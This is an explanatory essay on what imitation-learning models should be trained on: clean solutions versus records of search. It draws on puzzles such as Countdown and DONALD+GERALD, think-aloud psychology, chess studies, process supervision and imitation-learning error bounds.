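# Copying the search or copying the solution: what imitation learners should be trained on

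## What can a learner copy from a solved problem?

Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce recorded examples of behaviour. For a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, the examples are texts, and training adjusts the program until it predicts them well. Developers who use this method to teach models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic have to choose what the texts should contain. A solved problem always has an answer, usually has steps that lead to the answer, and sometimes has a record of the search that found those steps, including failed attempts. Outcome imitation trains a model on the answer, or on the steps without the search, while process imitation trains it on the record of the search.

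The difference is easy to see in Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few whole numbers, using each exactly once. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

A player might first notice that 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. That hits the target but leaves the 30 unused, and no operation on 32 and 30 gives 32. So the player goes back to the four original numbers, a move computer scientists call backtracking, and tries 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8, then 8 × 4 = 32.

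A developer could turn this episode into three different training texts. The shortest holds only the answer:

> (30 − 25 + 3) × 4

The second is the clean solution, which has the steps but no wrong turns:

> 30 − 25 = 5, leaving 3, 4, 5. 5 + 3 = 8, leaving 4, 8. 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target.

The third is a search trace, the whole search written out in the order in which it happened:

> Start: 25, 30, 3, 4. Try 25 + 3 = 28, leaving 30, 4, 28. Try 28 + 4 = 32, leaving 30, 32. The 30 is unused. 32 + 30 = 62, no. 32 − 30 = 2, no. 32 × 30 = 960, no. Go back to 25, 30, 3, 4. Try 30 − 25 = 5, leaving 3, 4, 5. Try 5 + 3 = 8, leaving 4, 8. Try 8 × 4 = 32. Target reached.

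In Countdown, the answer is an expression, so it is nearly the whole solution written on one line. In a school word problem, the answer is a bare number, which leaves out much more of the solution. A clean solution and a search trace can come from the same search. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made their clean solutions by taking search traces and deleting everything that wasn't on the successful path.

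The puzzle looks small, but the problem space (all the states it can be in, with the moves between them) is already too big to go through by hand. At the start there are six ways to pick two of the four numbers and four operations to apply to them, which makes 24 moves. The result replaces the pair, so three numbers remain, with three pairs and 12 moves. The last two numbers allow 4 moves. That gives

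$$\binom{4}{2}\cdot 4 \;\times\; \binom{3}{2}\cdot 4 \;\times\; \binom{2}{2}\cdot 4 \;=\; 24\times 12\times 4 \;=\; 1{,}152$$

possible paths. (The count allows one order per pair for subtraction and division. It also counts some solutions more than once: a player who starts with 30 + 3 = 33 or with 25 − 3 = 22 can end up at the same 8 × 4.) A fifth number multiplies the total by 40, to 46,080. A clean solution gets only one line longer when that happens, while a search trace can get very much longer.

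### What the training loss rewards

Before training, software cuts each text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and training pushes down a single number, the loss. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\leq t})\right]$$

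where $y_{t+1}$ is the next token, $y_{\leq t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and the average runs over the training texts $\mathcal{D}$. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

This formula does not account for whether a step is any good. In the third training text, the tokens of "25 + 3 = 28" have the same weight as those of "30 − 25 = 5". The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if nine traces in ten open with a move that the solver later abandons, the model with the lowest possible loss will also open with such a move nine times in ten. Qin and colleagues point out that a model trained on these traces learns to make the mistake before fixing it. But the model also gets examples of what to write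 after a failure, while the clean solution contains no text for the situation in which 32 is on the board and the 30 is still unused.

Developers can choose which tokens count toward the loss. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat the problem statement as input and compute the loss only on the text that should follow it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a training scheme that starts with clean solutions and then adds failed branches. When a branch breaks the rules of the task, the model is trained to produce a backtrack command that includes the step to return to and a reason supplied by a checking program. "Training on mistakes" can therefore mean several things, and it matters whether the model has to reproduce the wrong move or only the return from it.

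### The basic training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further with this same loss on chosen texts. It can be quick; Uesato and colleagues stopped after 70 updates, a little over two passes through about 7,000 grade-school word problems, because the loss on held-out examples had begun to rise.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs no example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model like this. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains, the company drew 16 attempts at each question and rewarded a correct answer and the required format, with no condition on the reasoning in between. Each attempt's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the others in its group:

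$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are right, each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, they all score the same, so the question contributes nothing. On a 2024 American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training.

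DeepSeek-AI says it skipped the fine-tuning stage in that experiment because a model that copies human reasoning can get no better than the humans it copies. That is an argument against imitation in general, but the question of what to copy remains, because R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned to predict a huge body of text. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reward can only amplify behaviour that already turns up in successful attempts.

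Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. DeepSeek made several smaller models by supervised fine-tuning on R1's output. These models did better than they would have if DeepSeek had trained them directly with the reinforcement learning it used on R1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

Best-of-n sampling draws n separate attempts from a trained model and counts the problem as solved if a checker finds a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a model that is right one time in ten solves the problem about 65% of the time with ten attempts. A model trained only on clean solutions can therefore still search by making many short attempts, and a fair comparison with a model trained on search traces has to allow this. The method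 needs a fast and reliable checker. Countdown has one, since anyone can redo the arithmetic, but many real problems don't.

### Copying a process and grading it

The word "process" has another use in this literature, which causes a good deal of confusion. In process supervision, a grader judges each step a model writes and training uses the grades, so nobody has to show the model a search or even a solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as a reward at every step, whereas outcome supervision gives only the total reward for a complete attempt.

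*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run at OpenAI. Human labellers marked steps in model-written mathematics solutions as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first wrong one. The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels, on 75,000 solutions, to train a separate reward model to predict whether each step was correct. They scored each whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. They then sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and kept the highest-scoring one, which was right on 78.2% of the test problems. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the labels.

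Process imitation can train a model to reproduce steps that a grader would mark as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues asked their graders to find the first major mistake, which includes any step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. In the search trace above, the step 25 + 3 = 28 is correct arithmetic, but it counts as a major mistake because no combination of 28, 30 and 4 makes 32. Their scheme then labels that step and every later one as incorrect, including the return and the three steps that solve the puzzle, while process imitation would train the model to reproduce them all.

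Graders needn't be that strict about exploration. One solution that Lightman and colleagues print looks for a square root of 2 modulo 23 by trying values. The first fails, the second leads to an even number where the problem asks for an odd one, and the solution then tries another root. Their reward model accepted every step. A step such as "try this value" makes no false claim when the value fails, but whether graders accept it depends largely on whether their instructions allow such steps.

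Older papers also draw the line between process and outcome in another place. Uesato and colleagues use "process-based" for copying worked solutions as well as for grading steps, but the solutions they copied were ordinary clean ones written by people, which makes this outcome imitation in the sense used here. Their comparison is still informative. Copying the worked solutions gave wrong final answers on 22.3% of problems, and reinforcement learning on the answers alone gave 23.5%, hardly a difference. Among the solutions that did reach the right answer, though, 11.4% contained a faulty step in the first case and 19.8% in the second. (The graders disagreed often enough to make those two figures rough.)

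### Where records of search come from, and why they are rare

Training on searches requires records from people, search algorithms or other language models. Algorithms are the easiest to record because the program prints every state it visits, down to lines like "7,16 unequal: No Solution" in the traces of Qin and colleagues. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) built its training set from such logs, but this only works where somebody can write a solver. Language models produce reasoning traces, the text before the final answer, on almost any subject and at low cost. But if training rewarded only the answer, as it did for R1-Zero, the trace may not reflect how the model reached it. People are the original source but have left the fewest records. A result about one kind of record shouldn't be assumed to hold for the others, because an algorithm's log is mechanical and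 exhaustive, a model's trace is a by-product of rewarding answers, and a person's report is partial.

Text by people is of course what language models mostly learn from, but nearly all of it was written after the search was over. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it hits another, which then becomes the pivot. The question is whether some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and no special knowledge, but by their account only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools such as the convex hull, which lead nowhere here. The solution is all over the internet, with very little about how those other approaches fail. It also opens by choosing a line that splits the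 points roughly in half, and a reader can't see why until the end. Xiang and colleagues write the real sequence as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where q is the question, the s are the published steps, a is the answer and the z are thoughts that never reach the page. They don't think this applies everywhere. For school algebra, the textbook steps are more or less how one finds the solution, so a learner that copies them loses little.

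Scientific papers have the same gap. In his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar complained that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work even when every fact in them is right. Li and Chen (2026) similarly argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that current papers present a result but leave out the intermediate reasoning and failed attempts. Web text is not much better. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues used a model to examine 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent.

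Publishing habits probably add to this. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 Registered Reports, which reviewers assess before the research begins, with 152 ordinary articles. Negative results made up 56% of the primary outcomes in the Registered Reports and 4% in the ordinary articles. The imbalance is not this large in every field. *The Uptake of Preregistration, and Its Impact on the Proportion of Supported Hypotheses, in Sports Science* reports that only 55.5% of the articles that stated a hypothesis found support for it. But even a paper that reports a failed hypothesis may omit the designs that the researchers abandoned along the way.

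Some researchers try to restore the missing thoughts. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats human writing as a compressed version of the thinking that produced it, and has a model infer what was lost. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives a model two consecutive parts of a web document and has it write the background knowledge and derivations that connect them. The prompt doesn't call for failed attempts. Since the model can see where the text is going, it will probably write a longer clean solution, and either way the added text comes from a model rather than the human writer.

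Asking the people who did the work is more promising, but Li and Chen see three obstacles. Papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know why they took each step, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Code versions and experiment logs can establish the order of events, but not the reasons for each step.

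## How do people search for solutions, and how much of the search can they report?

Psychologists recorded how people search for solutions long before anyone wanted the records as training text. Their main tool is the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. From the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used such transcripts to build a theory of problem solving and to write computer programs meant to follow the same steps as a person.

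One of their standard puzzles is an addition in which each letter stands for a different digit:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ------
  ROBERT
```

The solver is told that D is 5 and has to find the digits for the other nine letters. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the remaining digits, so testing them all at five a minute would take about 50 days. Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving*, a summary of their theory as it stood in 1970, reports that many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less.

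The way to solve the puzzle is to work on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. Counting from the right, the first column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the fifth column, O plus E gives O. Since 0 is taken, E must be 9, with a carry coming in and another going out. The leftmost column is then 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is at least 7. R is also odd, because the second column adds L to itself plus a carried 1. Since 9 is taken, R is 7 and G is 1. The third column adds A to itself and must end in 9, which is odd, so it needs a carry from the second. That makes A 4 and L 8. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain for N, B and O, and only N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2 fit.

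That solution contains no guesses. Simon and Newell report that people find the letters in roughly this order, but that they make mistakes along the way and have to go back.

Simon and Newell use "problem space" for the solver's own picture of the problem, which can differ from how an all-knowing observer would describe it. Each point in the space is a state of knowledge, or what the solver knows at that moment. After the first column, the state contains D = 5, T = 0 and the carried 1. An operator, such as working through a column, turns one state into the next. The solver repeatedly chooses which state to continue from (the current one or, in backtracking, an earlier one) and which operator to apply there.

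People search slowly, visiting states one at a time, and transcripts suggest a rate of about ten a minute. Their short-term memory holds around seven symbols, and storing one more in long-term memory takes five to ten seconds. With these limits, even a few thousand states are too many to search exhaustively in practice, so success depends almost entirely on choosing well which states to visit.

One common way to choose is means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, then finds an operator relevant to that difference and applies it. In the Countdown puzzle described earlier, a player who wants 32 and has a 4 might notice that 4 × 8 = 32, and then try to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Newell and Simon built the General Problem Solver around this procedure in 1957, and it was the centre of their theory for about ten years. Data from more tasks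 then persuaded them that it was a special case. The solver of DONALD + GERALD hardly uses it, because looking for a column that is nearly settled helps more than judging the distance to the goal.

### How a return shows up in the record

Newell and Simon studied transcripts by turning them into problem behaviour graphs. Each box is a state of knowledge, and each line is the operator the solver applied there. When the solver returns to a state, the analyst draws a new box, so time runs from left to right and then down the page.

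Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, print the start of one transcript, from a man they call Subject 3. He has T = 0 by the seventh line. He writes it in, looks for another T, finds none, and looks over the As, Ls and Rs. At line 20 he takes up the second column, and by line 22 he has worked out that R must be odd. In the next three lines he goes through the same column again to say why. In simplified form the graph looks like this:

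```
[D = 5] --column 1--> [T = 0, carry 1] --column 2--> [R is odd]
                              |
                      [T = 0, carry 1] --column 2--> [R is odd]
```

The lower row is a back-up, the graph's term for a return to an earlier state. Subject 3 went back to check a conclusion that was already correct, and he learned nothing new. The reason he gave was that any two numbers add up to an even number, which is false. He must have meant any number added to itself.

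His real wrong turns came later. By line 69 he had decided that the Ls were 3s, which fits the second column (3 + 3 + 1 = 7) but does not produce the carry needed in the third. At line 202 he was using 9 for R. The printed extracts run to line 286, where he was still working out which digits he had left, whereas the solution given above is a few sentences long.

Waterman and Newell also describe how people back out of a contradiction. Everyone they studied seemed to have a rule for tracing a false fact back to the earlier fact it rested on, and rejecting that too. This kind of backtracking carries information about what was wrong, whereas a program that simply returns to the last state and tries the next option doesn't need to know why the previous one failed.

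How often people go back to an earlier state depends partly on what they can write down. Simon and Newell found that when the current state is on paper, as in the letter puzzle, people nearly always carry on from there and go back only when they're in serious trouble. In chess, where a player has to picture the moves without touching the pieces, the search looks quite different.

### Chess players, physicists and mathematicians

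The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, from good club players to grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) summarises his findings and adds a think-aloud protocol from a college player looking at one of de Groot's positions. No player seemed to consider more than about a hundred positions in an analysis of up to fifteen minutes. Chess programs of the time considered from 50 to 800,000.

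De Groot called the pattern he saw progressive deepening. A player follows one line of moves a long way with hardly any branching, then goes back to the position on the board and starts again. The player often repeats the same first move but looks further ahead or at a different reply. The college player did this for almost 17 minutes. He considered 64 positions and made 23 fresh starts, but used only eight different first moves.

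He first considered capturing a knight with a bishop and decided that it won a pawn, then that it won a piece for a pawn. After five minutes, he looked for something better and tried five other ideas, but none looked promising. He returned to the capture, found a new reply for Black and concluded that the exchange gained nothing. Then he looked at an attack on the king, came back to the capture once more and chose it. It was the winning move, and four of the five grandmasters who analysed the position for de Groot had also chosen it. But according to Newell and Simon, he seems to have missed several essential features of the position.

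This record would be hard to turn into a clean solution. In Countdown, a program can delete every branch that doesn't lead to the target. Here the player considers the winning branch many times and reaches different verdicts, some of them wrong, so we can't separate the solution from the dead ends by looking at which moves he considered.

The college player kept restarting from the position on the board, whereas a computer would normally search depth-first or breadth-first. A depth-first program follows a line to its end, then steps back one move and tries the next alternative there. A breadth-first program looks at every position one move away before any that are two moves away. Newell and Simon explain the player's method by memory, since someone who always restarts from the board needs to remember only one imagined position and a rough verdict on each first move. Simon and Newell later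 pointed out that keeping a list of promising positions and jumping between them is more efficient in chess, but people can't hold the list in memory. Some features of a human search record therefore result from the limits of human memory, and a machine with a better memory might not need them.

Experts in other fields sometimes don't appear to search at all. In 1980 Jill Larkin and colleagues compared how experts and novices solve physics problems. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, novices work backward from the unknown quantity to the given ones, while experts work forward from the given quantities and are faster.

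A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope of length L and angle θ, and the problem is to find its speed at the bottom. A novice might start from $v^2 = 2aL$, see that a is missing, remember that acceleration comes from force, and look for the force. An expert sees a block on a slope, writes down the force $mg\sin\theta$, gets $a = g\sin\theta$ and ends with $v = \sqrt{2gL\sin\theta}$. They use the same equations in opposite orders, and the novice's order is means-ends analysis. If both write up their solutions neatly, the write-ups may be identical.

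Larkin and colleagues explain this by recognition. With experience, people recognize a familiar pattern and recall the right action directly. *Expertise in Problem Solving* adds that novices initially respond to a problem's surface features, while experts respond to its deep structure. On routine problems, then, the record of an expert's search may be very close to a clean solution, because the expert did little searching.

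The best evidence on unfamiliar problems comes from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, who had more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on them. *Learning to think mathematically* reports that in about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly picked an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. One pair calculated for the full twenty minutes and, when asked afterwards, couldn't say how the result would have helped.

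He contrasts them with a mathematician who could readily recall fewer of the necessary facts than most of the students could. The mathematician spent more than half his time trying to understand the problem. He had many ideas that could have misled him, but he kept commenting on his progress, for example that he didn't know where to start, or that only one step was missing. He dropped approaches that weren't working and solved the problem, which most of the students failed to do.

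Schoenfeld then taught a problem-solving course in which he went round the groups asking what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help them. Students took most of a semester to start asking themselves these questions out of habit. After the course, students stuck with one approach throughout in fewer than 20% of attempts, and more attempts succeeded. One pair gave up a false start after a few minutes, spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations, stopped because the work wasn't leading anywhere, and then found a solution quickly. The change in behaviour is easy to see in Schoenfeld's timelines, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because he was measuring his own course and describes no comparison group.

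These tapes suggest that a human record may not teach a learner to backtrack, because in most of the students' failed attempts they take a wrong approach and never turn back. The mathematician differs from the students in continually judging whether his current approach is worth more time, and a list of the approaches he tried would omit those judgements.

### Nearly 5,000 attempts at the Game of 24

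The classic studies often had only one or a few participants, because coding a transcript by hand takes so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software for most of this coding and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They recruited 700 people online in the United States and assigned 640 of them to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers between 1 and 13 and a fixed target of 24. The other 60 played in silence.

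Each participant had three minutes for each of ten puzzles, which ranged from easy to hard. Those who thought aloud were told to say everything that went through their minds, but were not asked to explain their thinking. If they were too quiet over a 20-second stretch, the software prompted them to say more. Of the 6,400 recordings, 4,947 were usable.

A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a search graph whose states were the numbers still available and whose moves were arithmetic operations. To check the model's coding, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. The model agreed with them less than they agreed with each other, but the difference was often small. The researchers needed about eight hours for their 50 graphs, while the model coded the entire set in under two hours for $74.

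The graphs show that players used addition most, multiplication and subtraction almost as often, and division far less. They tried more operations of every kind in failed attempts. Some of this difference must arise because failed attempts last longer, since players stop when they find the answer and otherwise continue until the three minutes are up. The longest human records will therefore tend to be those of failed attempts.

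Players rarely worked backwards. A subgoal, such as making a 4 and a 6 in order to multiply them, appears in 445 attempts, or 9%, and 58% of players never set one. Players who set exactly one solved the puzzle 65% of the time, against 53% for those who set none. With two or more the rate was 47%, which isn't reliably different from the rate with none. Subgoals may help, or easier puzzles may suggest them. The pattern was weaker or disappeared when Wurgaft and colleagues used other language models to do the coding, although those models made more errors.

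Division caused the most trouble. Players solved 20% of the puzzles that require it and 59% of the rest. Of those who failed on a puzzle that required division, 47% had never tried dividing anything. Their mistake was an omission, so their records contain no wrong step for a learner to recognise or a grader to mark.

People also made similar moves to one another. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much players of the same puzzle shared sequences of moves, on a scale from 0 (every sequence unique) to 1 (all identical). They compared the players with a program that made the same number of random legal moves. The players' sequences overlapped much more than the program's, most clearly for sequences of two or three moves, so players seem to share strategies that span several steps. However, random play is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how closely human search resembles any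 particular algorithm.

By the earlier count for four numbers, an exhaustive search of the same puzzle covers 24 first moves, 288 second moves and 1,152 third moves, or 1,464 in total. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second, and the log of a failed search would have a line for each. If people consider ten states a minute, the rate Simon and Newell estimated for other tasks, they get through about 30 in three minutes, or 2% of the total. They solved a little over half of the puzzles with that much search.

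The exhaustive log gives division as much space as addition. It includes every option, so if it ends without a solution, the puzzle has none, which a person's record can't establish. But the log doesn't show which moves looked promising, because the program didn't rank them. The person's choice of 30 moves out of 1,464 is evidence of what a good solver pays attention to, even if the person never explains the choice.

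### Does talking change the search?

All of this depends on what people say being a fair record of their thinking. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon gave the standard defence in their 1980 article *Verbal Reports as Data*, which distinguishes three levels of verbalisation. At level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words, such as "thirty minus twenty-five is five". At level 2, they translate into words a thought that has another form, such as a picture of a chessboard. At level 3, they do something extra, such as giving reasons for what they are doing. Ericsson and Simon argued that the first two levels don't change the course of thinking, though translating takes time, but that the third does.

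The wording of the instructions therefore matters a lot. Waterman and Newell asked solvers to say whatever was on their minds, however fragmentary or irrelevant, and asked for no explanations. Schoenfeld's classroom questions were at level 3, and he asked them to change how his students worked.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies that had compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked silently. Plain thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did. Instructions to explain or describe tended to improve performance, and talking of any kind tended to slow people down. This closely matches the predictions of the 1980 theory, which Ericsson also helped develop.

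In the Game of 24, silent players solved 53% of their puzzles, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same puzzles, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). The silent players were also significantly faster, averaging 117.7 seconds compared with 125.1. Since each puzzle had a time limit, slower play might account for some of the difference in solve rates.

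Wurgaft and colleagues also asked whether thinking aloud changed which puzzles were hard. They randomly split the people who thought aloud into two halves, whose success rates across puzzles correlated at 0.83. The correlation between people who thought aloud and silent players was 0.79, which isn't significantly lower. If talking had changed people's method, we would expect some puzzles to become relatively easier and others harder. But this evidence is indirect, because silent players leave no record of their steps to compare move by move.

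Some kinds of problem may also be exceptions. Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, where the solver is stuck until the problem suddenly looks different. It didn't make them worse at problems that people solve step by step. They proposed that insight relies on processes people can't put into words, and that talking interferes with those processes. Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results.

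Simon and Newell discuss a puzzle in which a tennis club wants to arrange a knockout tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. Anyone who starts drawing up pairings faces an enormous search. But each match eliminates one player, and 108 players have to go, so every arrangement takes 108 matches. Solving the Game of 24 rarely involves an insight like this, which makes the search unnecessary, so the good results for thinking aloud in that game may not carry over to problems solved this way.

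### Do the words carry information?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised a different objection in 1977. They argued that people who explain their own behaviour are often guessing at the causes, much as an onlooker would. One of their examples is an experiment by Norman Maier in which two cords hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution is to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord, which made it move. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most of them didn't mention the hint when he asked how they had found it. One, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

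Ericsson and Simon answered that people asked such questions have to give causes, often after the event, whereas people told to think aloud only have to report thoughts as they come. Their answer is good but incomplete. Someone thinking aloud in Maier's room could have reported the idea of a pendulum when it occurred to them, but not what brought it to mind. That omission is serious for a learner that is supposed to pick up how to find ideas.

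*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) examines whether transcripts of people thinking aloud contain information about their thinking that their behaviour doesn't reveal. The study used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised small programs meant to reproduce each person's choices. In one condition it saw only the choices, and in the other it also saw the transcripts.

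With the transcripts, the best program predicted choices the language model hadn't seen more accurately on average, and for 59.7% of the people. For 69.4%, it also belonged to a different class from the best program based on choices alone. Many of the programs based on choices alone calculated a value for each gamble and explicitly compared the two. With the transcripts, more than half of the people with such programs moved to a class in which the program first transforms and combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the transcripts reveal mechanisms that can't be identified from choices alone.

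The 69.4% is hard to interpret because this kind of search involves a lot of chance, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many people would have changed class if they had run the search a second time on the choices alone. The better fit is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the words carry some information of their own. However, choosing between two gambles is a much shorter process than solving a puzzle, and it has no dead ends to back out of.

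### What people leave out

People sometimes say nothing about their search. In the Game of 24, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, almost one in five, contained nothing about the game despite the reminders. Even fluent speakers skip things. Newell and Simon had to infer four of their chess player's 64 positions, although he talked at 115 words a minute. They thought de Groot's players might have considered more positions than the transcripts suggest, though not more than twice as many.

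Recognition is a bigger gap, because the person has nothing to report. De Groot tried and failed to tell strong players from weaker ones by search statistics, such as how many positions they looked at. A test of perception did separate them. He showed them a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. The grandmaster did it perfectly, and the weaker the player, the worse the result. Much of grandmasters' advantage seems to come from how they see the board before they start searching. A learner trained on the transcripts would see which moves the grandmaster considered, but not how those moves came to stand out from the thirty or so that are usually possible.

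More information is lost when an analyst turns what people said into a graph. Waterman and Newell's graph of Subject 3 leaves out the stretch in which he looks for a letter to work on. In the Game of 24, the graph can't include a remark that there must be some multiplication involved, because the remark isn't an operation on particular numbers, even though it may have ruled out a large part of the search. Chess players sometimes name several captures in a row without saying whether each one follows the last or corrects it, so the analyst has to work it out from the context. Raw transcripts keep these remarks but are much harder to read and check.

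People can also choose a problem space without saying so. Once a person sees the tennis puzzle as a matter of counting losers, almost nothing is left to work out, so a transcript might contain only the answer and a short justification. Critics complained that Newell and Simon's theory took the problem space for granted and explained only what happened inside it. Simon and Newell conceded that they had only fragmentary and conjectural answers about how people arrive at a representation.

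## Why might failed attempts teach more than clean solutions, and why might they not?

Records of search are longer than clean solutions, cost more to collect and contain many steps that lead nowhere, so a developer needs a good reason to train on them. The oldest reason comes from work on machines that learn to drive or play games by copying an expert. A good driver stays on the road, so recordings of good driving have no examples of getting back onto it. One small mistake can put the learner in a situation that none of the recordings cover, where another mistake is likely.

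### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing at most 1, and the learner's choice differs from the expert's with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. The total expected cost J then satisfies

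$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and up to T steps can go wrong after the first. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the extra loss can be as high as 25, half the maximum for the whole task. A learner that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose only Tε = 0.5.

The 25 is an upper limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the example of a learner that never recovers from its first mistake. With the same numbers, that learner loses about 11 of its 50 steps on average, still more than 20 times 0.5.

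Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers together with the earlier ones. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The limit becomes

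$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

where ε is now the learner's error rate in its own situations, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can undo the damage almost at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.5. If the damage is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 25 again. Recovery data therefore help only where recovery is possible. In a written puzzle it nearly always is, because the solver can go back to an earlier line.

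Like DAgger, a search trace shows a learner how to recover from wrong turns. But these are the wrong turns of whoever produced the trace, and the learner may make different ones.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed the training method in *RaC* to address this difficulty. They first trained a two-armed robot on ordinary demonstrations, then let it work while a person watched. When the robot was about to fail, the person took control, moved it back to a familiar position, completed the current part of the task and ended the run. For example, if the robot's spatula missed a burger, the person moved the arm back to where scooping starts and then scooped. They trained the robot on the person's actions, and on its own actions only from runs it had completed by itself.

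Returning to a starting position after a failed attempt should be easier to learn than completing the task. When a robot hangs a shirt, the shirt and hanger can start in many positions, but only one arrangement counts as a hung shirt. A robot that can reliably return to a starting position can try again, and its chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of tries.

With five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75%, though the comparison is loose because the robots and laboratories were different. When Hu and colleagues trained their own robot on full demonstrations, it needed at least twice as much data for the same performance. They also tried a version of DAgger in which the person mostly continues from wherever the robot is, and it did worse than going back first. Since both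 methods show the robot how to handle its own failures, the return itself seems worth copying. Ordinary recordings rarely contain one. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.68% of the episodes had a recovery.

### Does the cost really grow with the square?

The quadratic limit takes the error rate ε as given, but a longer demonstration also gives the learner more to learn from. Language models train on a logarithmic loss summed over the whole text, so lowering it makes the model more likely to get the entire sequence right. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with this loss, the number of demonstrations a learner needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it does when a solution is simply right or wrong, and that the learner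 uses the same network at every step and is capable of behaving exactly like the expert. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, learners did not fall further behind the expert as the task got longer.

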